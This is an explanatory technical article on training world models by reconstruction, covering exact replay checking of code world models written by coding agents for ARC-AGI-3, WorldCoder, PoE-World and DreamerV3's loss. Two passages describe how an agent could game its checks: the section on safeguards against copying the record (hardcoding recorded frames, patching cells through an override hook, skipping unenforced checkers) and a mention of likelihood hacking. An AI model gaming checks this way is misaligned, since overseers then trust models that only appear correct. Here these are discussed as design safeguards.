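# Training world models to reproduce observations, and how this can fail agents that plan with them

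## What is a world model, and what does it mean to train one by reconstruction?

A world model is an agent's internal model of its environment, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent, which may be a robot or a program that plays a video game, acts, observes the result and acts again. A model-based agent uses a world model's predictions to choose its actions, while a model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions tend to work well. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller was paired with a module that learned to predict the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

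*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) points out that an action in an unfamiliar environment may take time, change something permanently or lower the final score. Predictions are useful because they let an agent try an action in its model first and drop it if the result looks bad.

One way to train a world model is with a reconstruction objective, which requires the model to reproduce what the agent has already observed. A model does not need to be trained this way to count as a world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, defines world models by their ability to predict change in a form that supports decisions, and it explicitly does not require them to reconstruct a complete external world. Training a model to reconstruct observations therefore may or may not help the agent that uses it to act.

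### The corridor game

A small invented game can illustrate the terms, one whose rules and goal the player is not told. A corridor has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. The player starts at cell 0, the LEFT and RIGHT keys move the player one cell, and the goal is cell 7. A bar of four lit cells sits above the corridor. One bar cell goes out after every third action, and the attempt ends after twelve actions.

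The observation is what the player sees at one step, which here is twelve cells, eight for the corridor and four for the bar. The state is everything that determines what happens next, including whatever the observation leaves out. In this game, the state consists of the player's position p and the number n of actions taken so far. The player can read p exactly from the corridor, but the bar shows n only in steps of three.

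Because of that gap, an agent that looks only at the current picture cannot predict the bar. Suppose the player presses RIGHT and then LEFT. The player is back at cell 0 under four lit cells, and the picture is identical to the opening one. If the player now presses RIGHT, a bar cell goes out because this is the third action, whereas pressing RIGHT at the opening leaves the bar unchanged. The same observation can therefore come from two different states, in which the same action has different results. To predict the bar, the agent has to keep track of what has happened. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) presents a system that does this for games of this kind. It estimates the state from the first picture of a level and carries the estimate forward through every recorded action, instead of working it out afresh from the latest picture.

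A transition is the step from one state to the next under an action. RIGHT turns (p, n) into (p + 1, n + 1), and LEFT turns it into (p − 1, n + 1), if there is a cell to move to. A model also needs to turn states back into pictures. The part that does this is called the renderer in a program and the decoder in a neural network. The corridor's renderer draws the player at cell p and lights 4 − ⌊n/3⌋ bar cells, where the brackets mean rounding down. Finally, the model needs a rule for outcomes. The player has won if p = 7, the attempt is over if n reaches 12, and otherwise play continues.

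With these pieces an agent can plan, which means using the model to search for a sequence of actions with a good predicted outcome. The agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, so it can try out sequences of any length. Before the agent has pressed any key, a search from (0, 0) soon finds that seven presses of RIGHT lead to (7, 7), a win with two bar cells still lit.

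Some agents look ahead only during training. Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), trains an action-choosing network on sequences generated by its world model, then uses that network to act without planning. Errors in the world model can still affect the agent's behaviour, because the network learned from those sequences.

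### Two ways to demand reconstruction

In a neural world model, an encoder compresses observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the network's estimate of the environment's state. A decoder turns that list back into an observation. The reconstruction loss measures how far the reproduced observation is from the recorded one, and gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce it.

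An executable world model is a program, usually written by a coding agent, which is a language model that can write, run and edit code. Reconstruction here means exact replay verification. In the follow-up study *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) gave one group of agents a checking program that runs the recorded actions through the model and fails the model if any predicted picture differs from the recorded one in any cell. The agent reads the report and rewrites the code. This is "training" only in a loose sense, because it uses no gradients, but the model faces much the same requirement to reproduce the recorded observations.

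The corridor game shows how differently an averaged loss and exact replay verification can treat the same error. Suppose a model gets the movement right but leaves all four bar cells lit forever, and it is tested on a record of six presses of RIGHT. Its pictures are correct after the first two actions, have one wrong cell after each of the next three, and have two wrong cells after the sixth. In total, 5 of 72 cells are wrong, so the model is about 93% right. A loss that averages over cells would register a small error that further training could reduce. Exact replay verification fails the model at the third action and locates the wrong cell.

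A designer would want either mostly because rewards provide so little evidence to learn from. A reward is a number that the environment gives the agent when something goes well or badly, and in many tasks rewards are rare. In the corridor game, a player who presses keys at random will usually run out of actions before reaching cell 7. Twelve such actions show only that the attempt to reach the goal failed, but they also produce twelve new observations of twelve cells each, and a model's predictions can be checked against all 144 cells.

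Rewards can be far sparser in real tasks. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, where the player has to obtain twelve items in sequence and an episode can last 36,000 steps. *Model Predictive Control with Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2023) argues that sparse rewards provide a sparse learning signal, and proposes a reconstruction loss to enrich it. Such a loss can also teach an agent about its environment before it has been given a task.

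Learning from reward alone can cause a worse problem than slow learning. According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), the network's representations can collapse if the reward stays at zero for long. Roughly, when "no reward" is the right answer for every picture, the network can be right without telling the pictures apart, whereas reconstruction forces it to distinguish them. But the same paper finds that reward prediction is sufficient where rewards are frequent, so this reason for using reconstruction weakens as rewards become more common.

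### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

Much of the recent evidence on executable world models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the format. At each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action: a key press, an undo or a click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves while the player thinks. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the player can rely only on basic notions like objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

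Rodionov chose these games because they are simple enough for a program to capture their rules, while wasted actions hurt the player enough to make blind trial and error a poor strategy. One of them, code-named tu93, has a bar much like the corridor's. As Lehmann and colleagues describe it, the bar's 64 cells show the share of a hidden move budget that remains, rounded to the nearest cell. After one move, the bar drops from 64 lit cells to 63, which fits any budget from 43 to 127 moves. If the next move brings it down to 61, only budgets from 43 to 51 remain possible.

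Of the 135 games, 25 are public and contain 183 levels, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for the foundation's competition. Official scores come from the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones and different in kind. The foundation does not accept public-game scores as a measure of progress because designers can tune a system to games they have seen. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human play.

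Researchers can study the public games in detail, whereas ARC Prize reports only aggregate scores for the hidden sets, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* notes. Rodionov uses the public games to compare agent designs and makes no claim about unseen games. That is the right way to read such results, especially now that the best coding agents complete all 183 public levels.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If people need h actions for a level and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent's score for that level is

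min(115, 100(h/a)²).

An agent that never completes the level gets 0. With h = 10 and a = 20 the score is 100 × (10/20)² = 25. Without the square it would be 50, and the foundation thought that too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The cap of 115 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132, but the surrounding text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115.)

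The figure for h comes from members of the public who played each game once, without preparation. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who finished by how many actions they took and uses the upper-median player, who is third if four or five people finished. It originally used the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this changed because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach, however well the player did afterwards.

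Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the last contributes 5/15 of the score and the first 1/15. An agent that completes four of the five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, no matter how fast it is. The total score is the average over all games.

Actions in failed attempts also count. An agent that used all twelve actions in the corridor, used one more to restart and then walked straight to the goal would have a = 20. Reasoning, tool calls and moves inside a model don't count, so an agent can simulate any number of corridors without lowering its score. This favours agents that build models, and a test that also counted computation might rank agents differently.

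### What exact matching might do for an agent, and to it

Rodionov's first agent combined an executable model, prompts to simplify it and exact replay verification, so nobody could tell which component was responsible for its performance. The follow-up study separated these components. In setting it up, Rodionov named two ways that requiring exact reproduction might help an agent and two ways it might do harm.

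One hope is that mismatches will draw the agent's attention to visual clues it has overlooked. An agent that took the corridor's bar for decoration would fail the check at the third action and have to account for the missing cell. The report would contain no explanation, so the agent would still have to work out that the bar counts down to the end of the attempt.

The other hope is that comparing a world model with the record will keep the agent from planning in a world that does not exist. A false model can still be internally consistent. Suppose the model of the corridor leaves out the time limit. An agent could then plan to walk to cell 6, return to cell 0 to test an idea and then go to the goal, which takes 19 actions. The plan succeeds under the model's rules, and no amount of further simulation would reveal the flaw, but in the real game the attempt ends at the twelfth action. The record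 provides evidence from outside the model, so checking against it might prevent such plans. Rodionov treats a mismatch as concrete evidence that the model needs revision, but cautions that a match does not show that the model will be right in situations the agent has not yet met.

The opposite concern is over-engineering. An agent that has to get every cell right may write far more code than the game requires, using effort it could have put into playing. A related concern is that the agent will fit incidental visual details, which vary from picture to picture and have no bearing on what it should do. This concern predates coding agents. Zidan and colleagues note that Ha and Schmidhuber raised it about their own neural world model, since a network that learns to reproduce images may capture a lot of irrelevant detail and miss features that the task depends on.

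Rodionov did not think any of these trade-offs had an obvious answer in advance, and the corridor game suggests why. For an agent that wanders and experiments, the bar is the only visible sign of the limit that will end its attempt. But an agent that guesses the goal at once and walks there in seven actions never comes near the limit, so writing code for the bar doesn't help it.

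## How does exact replay checking train a world model written as code?

Rodionov's verification agent is a single coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, which works in a folder while it plays a game. At the start the folder holds templates for a world model, several checking programs and a small client that sends actions to the game. A separate script, the controller, starts the game, restarts a level after a failed attempt and sends the agent its prompts, but contains no logic for solving the game. The agent writes all the game-specific code and starts each new game with a clean folder.

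### The four parts of the model

Rodionov requires the agent to write the model in four parts with fixed inputs and outputs. The agent decides how each part works internally. Because the inputs and outputs are fixed, the same checking programs can run any model the agent writes.

The transition engine takes a state and an action and returns the next state, along with a status that shows whether the game is still running, the level is complete, or the attempt has failed. The agent decides what the state contains, except that it must include a level number.

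Initial-state reconstruction works out a level's starting state from its first picture. In some games that picture shows only part of the level, such as when the view scrolls. The agent may then write separate code that pieces together a larger map from all its attempts at the level, and the reconstruction function may load that map. Rodionov tells the agent to treat the map as a hypothesis and not to fill in unseen regions unless the evidence requires it.

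The renderer draws each picture from the state alone, so the picture can change only if the state does. If a bar cell goes dark in the corridor game, the agent has to work out what changed in the state. Requiring the model to reproduce the pictures therefore also constrains the rest of the model, not just the renderer.

The planner takes a state and returns a list of actions that completes the level, or reports that there is none. Rodionov expects a simple search to be enough in most games. Until the agent knows how to finish a level, it can write extra planners that aim for intermediate targets.

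### Replaying the record

Rodionov asks the agent to run the main checking program after every change to the model. The program takes each recorded attempt in turn, failed ones included, from level 1 up to the current level:

1. It reconstructs the initial state from the first picture, renders that state and requires the result to equal the first picture in every cell.
2. It gives the engine this state and the first recorded action, and requires the predicted status to equal the recorded one.
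3. If the game is still running, it renders the new state and requires all 4,096 cells to equal the recorded picture.
4. It feeds the new state and the next recorded action to the engine, and carries on to the end of the attempt.

In symbols, let aₜ be the action at step t, oₜ the recorded picture after it and gₜ the recorded status. The program computes

(sₜ, ĝₜ) = engine(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

and requires ĝₜ = gₜ at every step, and render(sₜ) = oₜ at every step where the game is still running.

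Some actions set off an animation, so the game returns several pictures. The program compares only the last, or "settled", picture, but the agent can still look at the others for clues. On the step that ends an attempt, the program compares only the status, so the renderer never has to draw a victory screen.

The model receives only the first recorded picture, so its state at step 40 comes from that picture and forty simulated actions. An error in a hidden part of the state can therefore go unnoticed for many steps, until it changes a cell. A more lenient test would restart the model from the recorded picture at every step, but that couldn't work for the corridor game, where one picture can belong to two different states.

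Completed levels also stay in the test. If the agent changes a rule to explain level 5 and the new rule contradicts something that happened on level 2, the replay fails on level 2.

A second program tests the planner on levels the agent has completed. For each level, it reconstructs the start, gets a plan from the planner and runs the plan in the engine. The test passes only if the plan completes the simulated level. It takes no actions in the real game, so it can't show that the plan would work there. Passing does show that the model contains a route to the goal, and the test can catch a later edit that breaks the planner. The level in progress is exempt because the agent may not yet know what completes it.

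### A first mismatch in the corridor game

Suppose the agent has pressed RIGHT twice. The player moved each time and the bar did not change, so the agent takes the bar for decoration and writes this (a simplified version of Rodionov's format):

```python
def engine(state, action):
    p = state["p"]
    if action == "RIGHT": p = p + 1
    if action == "LEFT":  p = p - 1
    return {"level": 1, "p": p}, "RUNNING"
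```

def renderer(state):
    corridor = [i == state["p"] for i in range(8)]
    bar = [True, True, True, True]
    return corridor + bar
```

The engine always returns "RUNNING" because the agent has not yet seen an attempt end. The program reproduces the whole record so far. Then the agent presses RIGHT a third time and runs the check again.

| Recorded action | Player's cell (predicted / recorded) | Lit bar cells (predicted / recorded) | Result |
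|---|---|---|---|
| none (first picture) | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | match |
| RIGHT | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | match |
| RIGHT | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 | match |
| RIGHT | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 | one cell differs |

The mismatch report would show that at step 3 of attempt 1, the model predicted the status correctly but got 1 of 12 cells wrong. It predicted that the last bar cell would be lit, but the recorded cell was dark.

To fix the one wrong cell at step 3, the agent might first try the rule that RIGHT turns off a bar cell. The replay starts again from the first picture and now fails at step 1, where RIGHT left the bar unchanged. A better rule is that the bar loses one cell every three actions. The existing state holds only the player's position, so the agent adds a counter n, which no picture shows directly. The engine raises n by one at each action, and the agent changes the renderer to light 4 − ⌊n/3⌋ bar cells. The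 revised program passes the replay.

Three presses of RIGHT aren't enough to identify the rule, though. A program that darkens one bar cell whenever the player stands at cell 3 or beyond would also pass the check. If the agent now presses LEFT, that program predicts four lit cells but the game shows three, so the next replay would rule it out.

If the agent wanders until the twelfth action, the status check finds an error in its program. The program correctly predicts that the bar will be empty, but it also predicts that play will continue, while the recorded status is game over. The replay reports the difference, and the agent can add the missing rule. Rodionov's controller also prompts the agent after each failed attempt to explain the failure and improve the model. But the agent had to lose an attempt to get this evidence.

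### Safeguards against copying the record

The easiest way for a renderer to pass the check is to look up the recorded picture for each step, but such a renderer could not predict any step beyond the record. Rodionov therefore forbids the agent from loading recorded observations into the engine, the renderer or the reconstruction function, apart from the first picture and the saved map.

The fixed inputs make hardcoding a little harder, because the renderer doesn't receive the attempt or step number. But the state may contain a step counter, as the corridor model's must, and an agent could type special cases into the code by hand without loading anything. To discourage this, Rodionov instructs the agent to hardcode as little as possible, keep facts about particular levels separate from the rules, and replace special cases with shared rules. Whenever the agent hands back control, the controller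 also prompts it to simplify the model, with one light prompt early in the game and a series of four later on. The replay check itself doesn't measure how general the code is.

Strict equality can also fail a whole model over one flickering cell that the agent cannot explain, even if the agent understands the game well. Rodionov therefore provides an override hook, a function that can alter a rendered picture just before the comparison. Unlike the renderer, it receives the attempt and step numbers, so the agent can use it to patch one cell in one picture. The agent is not allowed to put game rules or planning into it. Whenever an override changes a picture, the checking program prints a warning. Rodionov tells the agent to treat this warning as "modeling debt", a sign that the model still lacks some rule, object or hidden variable.

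In the corridor game, the agent could use the hook to darken the last bar cell at step 3 of attempt 1. The replay would then pass with a warning. But the patch would have no effect at step 6 or in attempt 2, and the planner would still plan as if there were no time limit. Without the warning, an agent that saw only "passed" couldn't tell a patched model from a repaired one.

Rodionov tells the agent to run both checking programs after each modification, but the controller doesn't enforce this. The controller monitors only progress in the game, such as the level, the status and the number of actions taken, and not the checkers' output, so an agent whose model fails the replay can go on playing. Rodionov's first agent had stricter instructions to run its plans through a program that stopped at the first wrong prediction, but it could bypass that program too.

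### In what sense is this training?

This procedure improves the code in the folder and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workspace Optimization* that this can still count as training, since a system that cannot alter its weights can learn by editing the material it reads and runs. In their comparison, programs and notes correspond to parameters, recorded evidence to training data, written feedback to gradients, and counterexamples to the loss. A counterexample is a recorded event that the current program gets wrong.

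Their own system for ARC-AGI-3, DreamTeam, divides the work among six language-model agents, with jobs such as reading the picture, predicting the next state and choosing the action. The world model predicts the result of each action before it is taken, and DreamTeam compares the prediction with what happens. It mostly compares structured descriptions of the scene rather than raw cells, and as a further test, a renderer turns the description back into a picture. After each edit, DreamTeam replays a window of earlier transitions, whereas Rodionov's program replays everything.

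Sarafian and colleagues give a small example of a repair. A program contains the rule that LEFT moves the player one cell, but pressing LEFT next to a wall leaves the player in place. If the agent changes the rule so that LEFT does nothing, the replay fails at an earlier moment when LEFT did move the player. Together, the two cases suggest a rule about walls. The agent uses these replay failures to guide each repair, whereas neural network training uses calculus to trace the error back from the output to the weights that caused it.

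In the game tu93, DreamTeam's model predicted that an obstacle would block the player, but when the agent pressed RIGHT, the attempt ended. The error had two causes. The agent that read pictures had not identified the obstacle as an object, and the agent responsible for the rules had no rule that touching it was fatal. DreamTeam sent each agent the part of the mismatch it was responsible for. The repaired model treated contact from the side as lethal, so the player went around and entered from below.

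Replay feedback guides changes to the program in roughly the way a loss guides changes to parameters, but the changes are made differently. A gradient gives a direction of change for every parameter, and a small enough step in that direction usually lowers the loss. A counterexample shows where the program failed and what the right answer was, but the language model has to come up with a rule that would have given that answer. Its ability to do so comes from earlier training, which the procedure doesn't change. Two agents with the same report may make quite different repairs, and either repair might make the world model worse. "Search guided by tests" may therefore be a more accurate description. The subtitle of *PatchWorld* (2026), another system for executable world models, uses a phrase with much the same meaning, "gradient-free optimization".

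### The origins in WorldCoder and Code World Models

Two research groups independently published earlier versions of the idea in 2024. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent that writes a Python program to explain its experience in simple grid games and planning tasks. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which uses WorldCoder as a point of comparison, describes the procedure. The agent first acts at random and stores each transition. A language model then writes one function to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. When the program mispredicts stored transitions, WorldCoder picks one of them and has the language model revise the code, working on the two functions separately.

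WorldCoder also revises its program when the planner cannot find a way to the goal. Tang and colleagues call this principle optimism, which requires the program to leave the planner some way to obtain reward as well as explain the past. If a corridor player has never won, a program in which no cell gives any reward would fit the record perfectly but give the agent no reason to go anywhere. An optimistic program has to contain a guess, perhaps that cell 7 is the goal, which the agent can test by walking there. Rodionov's planner check has no such requirement for a level that the agent hasn't completed.

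The other group was Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*. Their language model received a written description of each environment and ten recorded runs of at most 100 steps, and wrote a program that took the current state and an action and predicted three things: the next state, the reward and whether the episode had ended. They scored a program by the fraction of these predictions it got right,

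A = (1/N) Σ (⅓[next state correct] + ⅓[reward correct] + ⅓[ending correct]),

where each bracket is 1 or 0 and N is the number of recorded transitions.

Over six presses of RIGHT in the corridor, a program that never changes the bar gets the next picture wrong only at the third and sixth presses if the test supplies the recorded picture before each press. It gets the reward and the ending right every time, so A = (4 × 1 + 2 × ⅔)/6, or about 0.89. Rodionov's replay never supplies a corrected picture, so the same program would be wrong from the third press onwards.

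Dainese and colleagues used this score to guide a search over many candidate programs, so partial credit determined which programs were developed further. At each point, the search could ask the language model to write new lines of code, improve a program that ran, or fix one that crashed. To improve a program, the model was given one transition that the program had predicted wrongly, along with the correct answer. To fix a crash, it was given the error message and had at most three attempts. The search stopped when a program reproduced every transition exactly, which counted as full success, or when the budget of calls ran out.

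For comparison, Dainese and colleagues rebuilt WorldCoder's original method of choosing which program to repair. It draws a random number for each program from a distribution that depends on the share r of tests passed, and repairs the program with the highest draw. With their settings, the average draw starts at (1 + 5r)/7. This is 0.71 for a program that passes 80% of its tests and 0.43 for one that passes 40%, so the method usually repairs the better program but sometimes picks the other. This guards against repeatedly repairing a program whose basic idea is wrong. Dainese and colleagues thought their own search did somewhat better because it could also start afresh and so produced more varied programs.

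Rodionov did not need to keep and rank drafts. One agent maintains one program, reads the mismatch report and decides what to change. But this agent has no written description of the game and no access to the true state, so it needs a renderer and a way to reconstruct the initial state. The program of Dainese and colleagues received the state directly and needed neither.

### What exact matching presupposes

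Exact matching makes sense only if the same actions from the same start always have the same results. Rodionov tells the agent that this is true of the games. WorldCoder and Dainese and colleagues also assume it, though the latter acknowledge that a program's predictions are hard to verify in a world with chance or hidden information, because a given input has no single right answer. They made the monsters stand still when they tried their method on Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which monsters normally move at random.

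The check can go badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the corridor game had a lamp that was lit or dark after each action with equal probability, whatever the player did. A program that correctly modeled the lamp as a fair coin toss would match all the pictures in a ten-action record only once in 1,024 tries on average, while a program that stored the ten recorded results would match every time. The check would therefore accept the stored results and almost always reject the correct program. If the player then made a second attempt with the same ten key presses, the lamp would almost certainly behave differently, and no deterministic engine could match both attempts. Only the override hook, which receives the attempt number, could make such a record pass.

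Readings from physical sensors cause a related difficulty, because two readings of the same temperature may differ in the fourth decimal place, whereas two coloured cells in ARC-AGI-3 either match or don't. A designer could accept predictions within some tolerance, but small errors add up during a long replay. If a model's estimate of a robot's speed is off by 0.01 units per step, its predicted position is off by 0.1 units after ten steps and by 1 unit after a hundred. The designer would have to either set the tolerance so wide that it hides real mistakes or restart the test from the recorded state, which gives up the check on hidden variables.

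Using GPT-4 Turbo as the language model, Dainese and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.91 in environments with discrete actions and 0.40 in those with continuous actions. The continuous environments also involve more complicated physics, including simulated humanoid bodies, so exact comparison may not have caused the gap. Still, the approach worked best in environments roughly like those in ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov did not test noisier or less structured environments and makes no prediction about them.

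### Programs for worlds that involve chance

If the world involves chance, the natural replacement for exact matching is to score a model by the probability it gave to what happened. The fair-coin program gives each lamp result a probability of ½, so ten results have a log-likelihood of 10 × ln ½, about −6.9. A program that is certain the lamp will be lit gets minus infinity the first time the lamp is dark. The correct program can therefore score higher than a confidently wrong one, which was not possible with exact matching.

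Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, built a world model on this principle for two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. The programs are deterministic, but the system turns each prediction into a probability distribution that peaks at the predicted value and gives every other value a small probability. Where a program makes no prediction, the system treats every value as equally likely.

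The system then multiplies the distributions together, after raising each one to the power of a weight:

p(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ.

Suppose the player presses RIGHT next to a wall. One program predicts a move and gives left, stay and right the probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Another predicts that the wall blocks the player and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the programs have weights of 1 and 2, each probability is raised to the power of its program's weight, and the results are multiplied to give 0.001, 0.064 and 0.008. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 1% for left, 88% for stay and 11% for right. Piriyakulkij and colleagues fit the weights by gradient descent or a similar method to make the recorded observations as probable as possible, and delete programs whose weights fall below a threshold. They repeat the process when new observations arrive.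 The language model's weights stay fixed, but gradients now adjust the weights of the programs in the world model, so the procedure lies somewhere between Rodionov's and the training of an ordinary neural network.

The *PoE-World* agent scored points in Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game in which the first points come from collecting a key, after a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. An agent that planned with WorldCoder's model scored nothing, and neither did a standard model-free method after 20 million steps. WorldCoder's program for the game was under 100 lines long and let the player fly freely around the map, while the *PoE-World* model ran to more than 4,000 lines and modeled platforms and ladders. In Pong, the *PoE-World* agent lost by about 12 points on average and the WorldCoder agent by 17, while the model-free method won by 17 after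 20 million steps.

The *PoE-World* model would have failed Rodionov's check almost at once, because it predicted the complete next observation correctly on only 31% of randomly chosen frames of Montezuma's Revenge. Piriyakulkij and colleagues improved its planning by adding hard constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes. With the constraints, the number of successful plans rose from two to five out of nine, while prediction accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 31%. Nine attempts is a small sample, but if the result holds up, the kind of errors a model makes can matter more to a planner than their number.

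The system depends on a good description of the scene. It receives a list of objects with positions and velocities rather than pixels. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two games.

A language model rewarded for high likelihood could also inflate its score without improving its predictions. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) explains that some programming languages for probabilistic models include a command that adds an arbitrary value to the program's score, which the language model could use. *PoE-World* probably avoids this particular trick because the language model writes plain code and the surrounding system computes the probabilities. In worlds where an exact replay check can be used, it has the advantage of having no score to inflate.

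Other work from 2026 has begun to extend executable models to worlds with chance. *CASSANDRA* learns code for an environment's deterministic variables and models the rest probabilistically. It also ran WorldCoder for comparison, but only to model the deterministic variables. WorldCoder usually continues until its code explains every stored transition, but in this comparison it stopped after ten rounds without improvement. *Mind-Studio* generates programs for partially observable games, three of which involve chance. Of these, it reports clear gains over other methods in Assault and Alien, and competitive results in Skiing. Its programs draw the scene as abstract objects, so they too leave out much of what the player sees.

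## How does a reconstruction loss train a neural world model?

A neural world model can start from the pixels themselves, and because its loss scores probabilities, it can also handle chance.

The Dreamer agents are the main example. Hafner and colleagues ran the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed account of the same design.

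### The parts of the model

DreamerV3's latent state has two pieces. The recurrent state hₜ carries what the model remembers from earlier steps, and the code zₜ records what the frame at step t shows. Six components work with them (the sign ~ means "drawn at random from"):

- The sequence model updates the memory after each action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder looks at the frame and writes the code: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ).
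- The dynamics predictor guesses the code without the frame: ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ).
- The decoder redraws the frame: ôₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ).
- The reward predictor estimates the reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ).
- The continuation predictor estimates whether the episode goes on: ĉₜ ~ p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

Here oₜ is the recorded frame, aₜ₋₁ is the action just before it, rₜ is the reward, and cₜ is 1 if play continues and 0 if it has ended. The code is like a sheet of multiple-choice answers. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) uses a DreamerV3 set-up in which the code has 32 answers with 32 options each. Nobody defines the questions in advance, so training determines what each answer stands for.

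The sequence model and dynamics predictor roughly correspond to Rodionov's transition engine, and the decoder to the renderer. But Rodionov's program reads a picture once, at the start of an attempt, whereas Dreamer's encoder reads every frame during training.

### The training objective

DreamerV3 learns from stored sequences of 64 steps. For each sequence, gradient descent lowers

L = E_q Σₜ [ L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep ],

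where

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ]).

E_q is the average over the codes that the encoder might draw. The prediction loss, L_pred, is the sum of three terms, one each for the frame, the reward and the continuation flag. Each term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to what was recorded. The frame term is the reconstruction loss.

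KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ_z q(z) ln(q(z)/p(z)).

In this case q is the model's estimate of the code after seeing the frame, and p is its prediction beforehand. Suppose the model in the corridor game does not count actions. It can at best learn that a bar cell goes out on one move in three. If q gives probability 1 to the bar's true state, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.10, when a cell goes out and ln 1.5, or about 0.41, when none does. A model whose recurrent state keeps count can predict the bar exactly, which makes the divergence zero, so training to lower the divergence encourages the model to count.

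DreamerV3 reduces the gap between q and p by moving each towards the other. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats what is inside the brackets as fixed. L_dyn, the dynamics loss, therefore moves only the prediction towards the encoder's estimate. L_rep, the representation loss, moves the estimate towards the prediction, which makes the code more predictable. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn because the encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by producing the same code for every frame. The reconstruction loss works against this, since a decoder can't redraw the bar from a code that omits it unless the recurrent state already holds the information.

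The max(1, …) is a further safeguard. Once the divergence falls below 1, it stops producing gradients, and training concentrates on the prediction loss. In a world as small as the corridor, a predictor that gave the bar an even chance of changing at every step would have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, each time. If it predicted everything else perfectly, the total would stay under the threshold, and the KL terms would never train it to count steps. In a richer game, the same threshold covers the uncertainty in the whole code, leaving less room for the predictor to ignore any one thing.

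### Where the objective comes from

The sum of a reconstruction term and a KL term comes from a standard inequality. The probability that a model gave to a frame before seeing it is an average over all the codes it thought possible. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

ln p(oₜ | hₜ) = ln Σ_z p(z | hₜ) p(oₜ | hₜ, z) ≥ E_q[ln p(oₜ | hₜ, z)] − KL[q ‖ p].

Lowering the two loss terms on the right therefore raises a lower bound on the probability that the model gave to the record. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes Dreamer as maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the observations and rewards, given the actions. Because of its weights and threshold, DreamerV3's loss is not exactly this bound.

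The random lamp from the previous section shows how randomness affects the bound. Before each frame, a good model assigns probability 1/2 to the lamp being lit. After seeing the frame, the encoder assigns all its probability to the lamp's actual state, so the divergence is ln 2 and the decoder can reconstruct the lamp without error. Over ten frames the divergence adds up to 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, the same total as for the fair-coin program.

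### Why squared pixel error is a likelihood

Designers often describe the reconstruction loss as squared error, which looks quite different from −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The two agree if the decoder's output is the centre of a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each pixel. If pixel i has recorded brightness oᵢ and the decoder draws ôᵢ, a Gaussian of width σ gives

−ln p(o | h, z) = Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / (2σ²) + constant.

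The constant doesn't depend on the decoder's output, so it doesn't affect the gradients. Without it, and with σ = 1, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If a corridor model draws one dark cell (0) as fully lit (1), that error adds ½ to the loss.

The width σ sets how heavily the loss weighs pixel errors against the predictability of the codes. With σ = 0.1, the same wrong cell would add 50 to the loss, so training would favor much less predictable codes if they prevented the error.

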